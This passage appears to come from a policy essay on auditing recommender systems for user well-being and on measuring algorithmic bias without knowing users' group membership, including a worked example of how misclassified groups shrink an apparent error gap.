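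Well-being is even harder to verify. Even if a platform shared all its records, an auditor might find that heavy users are more often depressed without being able to tell whether heavy use causes depression or depression causes heavy use. Stray and colleagues think experiments on the platform itself may be the only reliable test in such cases.

A law that sets a numerical target, as the American settlement with Meta did, avoids much of this uncertainty, but companies may meet the target in unhelpful ways. As a compromise, the law could name the value and require each company to choose a measure and target and publish them in advance, so that a regulator could challenge a poor choice. Stray and colleagues discuss a useful addition, a public log of the purpose of each change to a recommender, the evidence the company had and what it altered. This would not prove that users were better off,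 but it would make it harder for a company to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

### Measuring bias without knowing who people are

To compare how well a system serves different groups, a company has to know or guess who belongs to each. Collecting that information can harm people through leaks, misuse or the intrusion itself. Under EU data protection law, companies may not process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This restriction does not cover gender or age.

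Guessing users' traits avoids asking them an awkward question but is still intrusive. Some users Chen and colleagues interviewed felt insecure about a system doing this, while others did not mind because the guess was not "real". One accepted it only if the platform kept the result secret.

Guesses also tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have error rates of 10% and 20%, and software puts a random fifth of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates are then

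$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 12\% \qquad 0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 18\%$$

The gap appears to be 6 points when it is really 10. With 5% of people in the wrong group, it would appear to be 9. A company can correct for this if it knows how often the guesses are wrong, but only if the mistakes are random. If the software mostly misclassifies people whom the system serves unusually well or badly, the correction will be wrong.

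Asking people about their background is more accurate, but those who distrust the company may refuse to answer, and they may also be the ones it serves worst. For speech recognition, a company can pay volunteers to state their background and record test sentences, so it doesn't need to label its customers. This works less well for a recommender, whose results depend on each person's history.

Refusing to collect data on gender or ethnicity protects privacy but leaves any bias in place, because a model can infer these from other information. LinkedIn had to use gender to correct scores that underrated women. Article 10 of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

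A company can apply the same principle more widely by separating measurement from use. A small audit team or an outside body could hold the group labels and report only averages, so the engineers who build the model never see anyone's ethnicity. Averages for very small groups would still need protection because they could reveal something about an individual. Adding random noise helps, but noise that barely affects an average over 100,000 people can hide a large gap in a group of 40. For groups that small, the company would do better to ask people directly how well the system works for them.
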